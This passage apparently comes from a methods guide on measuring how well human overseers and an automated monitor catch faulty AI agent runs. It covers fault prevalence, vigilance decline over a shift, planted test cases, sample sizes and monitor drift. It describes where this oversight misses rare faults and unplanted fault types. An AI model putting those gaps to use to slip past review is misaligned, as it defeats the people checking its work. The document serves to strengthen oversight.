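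#### Why a half-faulty test looks too good

A test in which half the cases are faulty overstates how well people will do at work. In the test, they catch a larger share of the faults, and more of their flags are correct. Suppose they flag 75% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones. In the test, 88% of their flags would be correct. At the same rates, only about 40% would be correct if they reviewed the agent monitor's alerts, and fewer than 1% if they reviewed all runs. They would probably also catch less than 75% of the faults at work.

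A test with a realistic share of faults often needs too many cases to be practical. To include 152 faulty cases, a team would need about 1,900 cases at a fault rate of 8%, or 152,000 at one in 1,000. A reasonable compromise is to compare displays with perhaps 10–20% of cases faulty, without telling participants the share, and then plant a few faulty cases in real work to measure how much detection drops when faults are rarer. In Peltier and Becker's study, students' accuracy with common targets correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy with rare ones, so the ranking of people carried over fairly well, but it is unknown whether the ranking of displays does too.

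Sensitivity (d′) can be misleading when the share of faults changes. Peltier and Becker's students found 40% of the targets when 10% of screens had one and 58% when half did, with false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 2%. These averages give a d′ of 2.4 for rare targets and 2.3 for common ones, which makes the students look slightly better at the task on which they missed more. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, discuss an alternative that allows the two bell curves to have different widths:

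dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Studies of baggage screening support a value of about 0.6 for s, which gives 1.6 for rare targets and 1.7 for common ones. The best value for agent traces is unknown, so it is safest to compare displays at the same share of faults and report both rates.

### Attention over a long watch

Norman Mackworth began studying vigilance in 1943 to find out why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He and later researchers found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on.

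The decline also affects people who supervise automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. Molloy and Parasuraman, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), included one failure in a 30-minute session. In two of three conditions, more people caught it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

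Newer evidence from airports suggests that the decline depends on workload. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues followed 22 baggage screeners for four months as they worked for up to an hour at a time. The screeners' hit rate stayed stable at low and average workloads, but at high workloads it fell as the session went on, while they spent less time on each image. In an earlier airport study that the paper cites, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of test items at first, but 87% after 30 minutes.

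The screeners in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results may understate the decline for people who have to continue. However, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, although breaks did reduce distress.

People may miss rare targets partly because their attention fades. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens, with a target on either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered,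 so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that did.

A 20-minute test cannot show how a display performs in the third hour of a shift. At least some test sessions should last as long as a real shift, include the overseer's other duties, and have as many faults near the end as near the beginning.

### AI aids and planted cases as remedies

An AI aid can help people find rare targets, but its timing matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared ways of showing a computer's marks on breast X-rays. People missed fewer cancers when they searched first and then saw the marks than when the marks were there from the start, without raising more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites other work in which people relied too heavily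 on marks that appeared at the start. An agent display could similarly hide the monitor's assessment until the overseer has made a first judgement, though this would slow down live monitoring.

Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), "probe trials" are planted cases followed by feedback, unrelated to the probes that read a model's activations. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Their hit rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers mixed in planted targets, without a significant change in false alarms.

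In another of these experiments, planted cases did not help students find a kind of target that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, and did not inspect more shapes overall. Planting only cases of deleted files could therefore leave overseers no better at noticing leaked passwords.

The planted cases in the eye-tracking experiment also doubled the share of screens with a target, from 20% to 40%. Doubling the share of problems among the agent monitor's 109 daily alerts would require about 11 planted cases, which would take nearly two hours to check. A couple of planted cases a day may not help people find more faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with double screening. For the most serious alerts, a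 second independent check may be a better use of time.

### How many cases and people

Suppose the team hopes the checklist will raise the hit rate from 60% to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise if it is real (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if the displays are equally good. The number of faulty cases per display is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

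Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. This gives (1.298 + 0.549)² / 0.0225, or about 152.

The formula assumes that the 152 judgements are independent, as if each came from a different person. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, because a careful person catches more faults throughout. If each person judges m faulty cases and the correlation between their judgements is ρ, the team has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight faulty cases each and a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 258 judgements, or 33 people per display. With 20 cases each, it still needs 23 people. The faults also have to vary between people, because if everyone judges the same eight, the result may apply only to those eight.

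In the trace study that compared a plain log with a combined display, 12 people made a total of 24 judgements of wrong answers with each display. Even if those judgements were independent, a test of that size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong answers caught from 60% to 75%. It would have an 80% chance only if the share rose from 60% to about 93%. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, which is compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. A result like this cannot show that two displays are equally good, or that a new one is safe.

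A 12-person study is still useful for finding faults in the design. If one user in five misreads a green check mark, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will misread it. Researchers can watch the mistake happen, ask the participant about it and fix the display before paying for a larger test.

### Checks after launch

Airports have long used planted cases to test their screeners. Their X-ray machines add images of weapons and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at one airport. Screeners who found more of these images also caught more of the real forbidden items that testers tried to smuggle through security. But screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the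 real ones, so planted cases are better for comparing people or tracking changes than for estimating how many real threats get through.

A screener needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. The number had risen to 189 by the last six months, when most screeners were finding nearly all the images, perhaps because they had seen those images before. An AI team should likewise keep replacing its planted cases, especially the easy ones. An overseer who sees three planted cases a day would need about 33 working days to judge 100 of them. The software must also intercept any response to a planted case, so that nobody halts a real agent or calls an engineer because of it.

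Some planted runs should enter the system before the automated monitor, because runs inserted among the alerts test only the person. A random sample of real unflagged runs gives little information about rare misses. If a team checks 300 runs and finds no problems, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 99 missed problems a day in the agent example. Including the highest-scoring unflagged runs makes the review more useful.

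The monitor's scores can also drift. If its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, daily alerts increase from about 109 to 209, and the share of alerts that are real falls from 8% to 4%. To find the cause, the team can score the same stored runs every week. If the scores for those runs change, the monitor has changed, but if only the live scores rise, the agents or their work have changed.

When the company replaces the model behind its agents, the team has to repeat the display test with faulty runs from the new model. The team also has to retrain and retest any probe, because the new model's activations differ. At three planted cases a day, collecting 152 takes about ten working weeks, so a large fall in the hit rate could go unnoticed for most of that time. The team should plant far more cases in the first weeks after the change.
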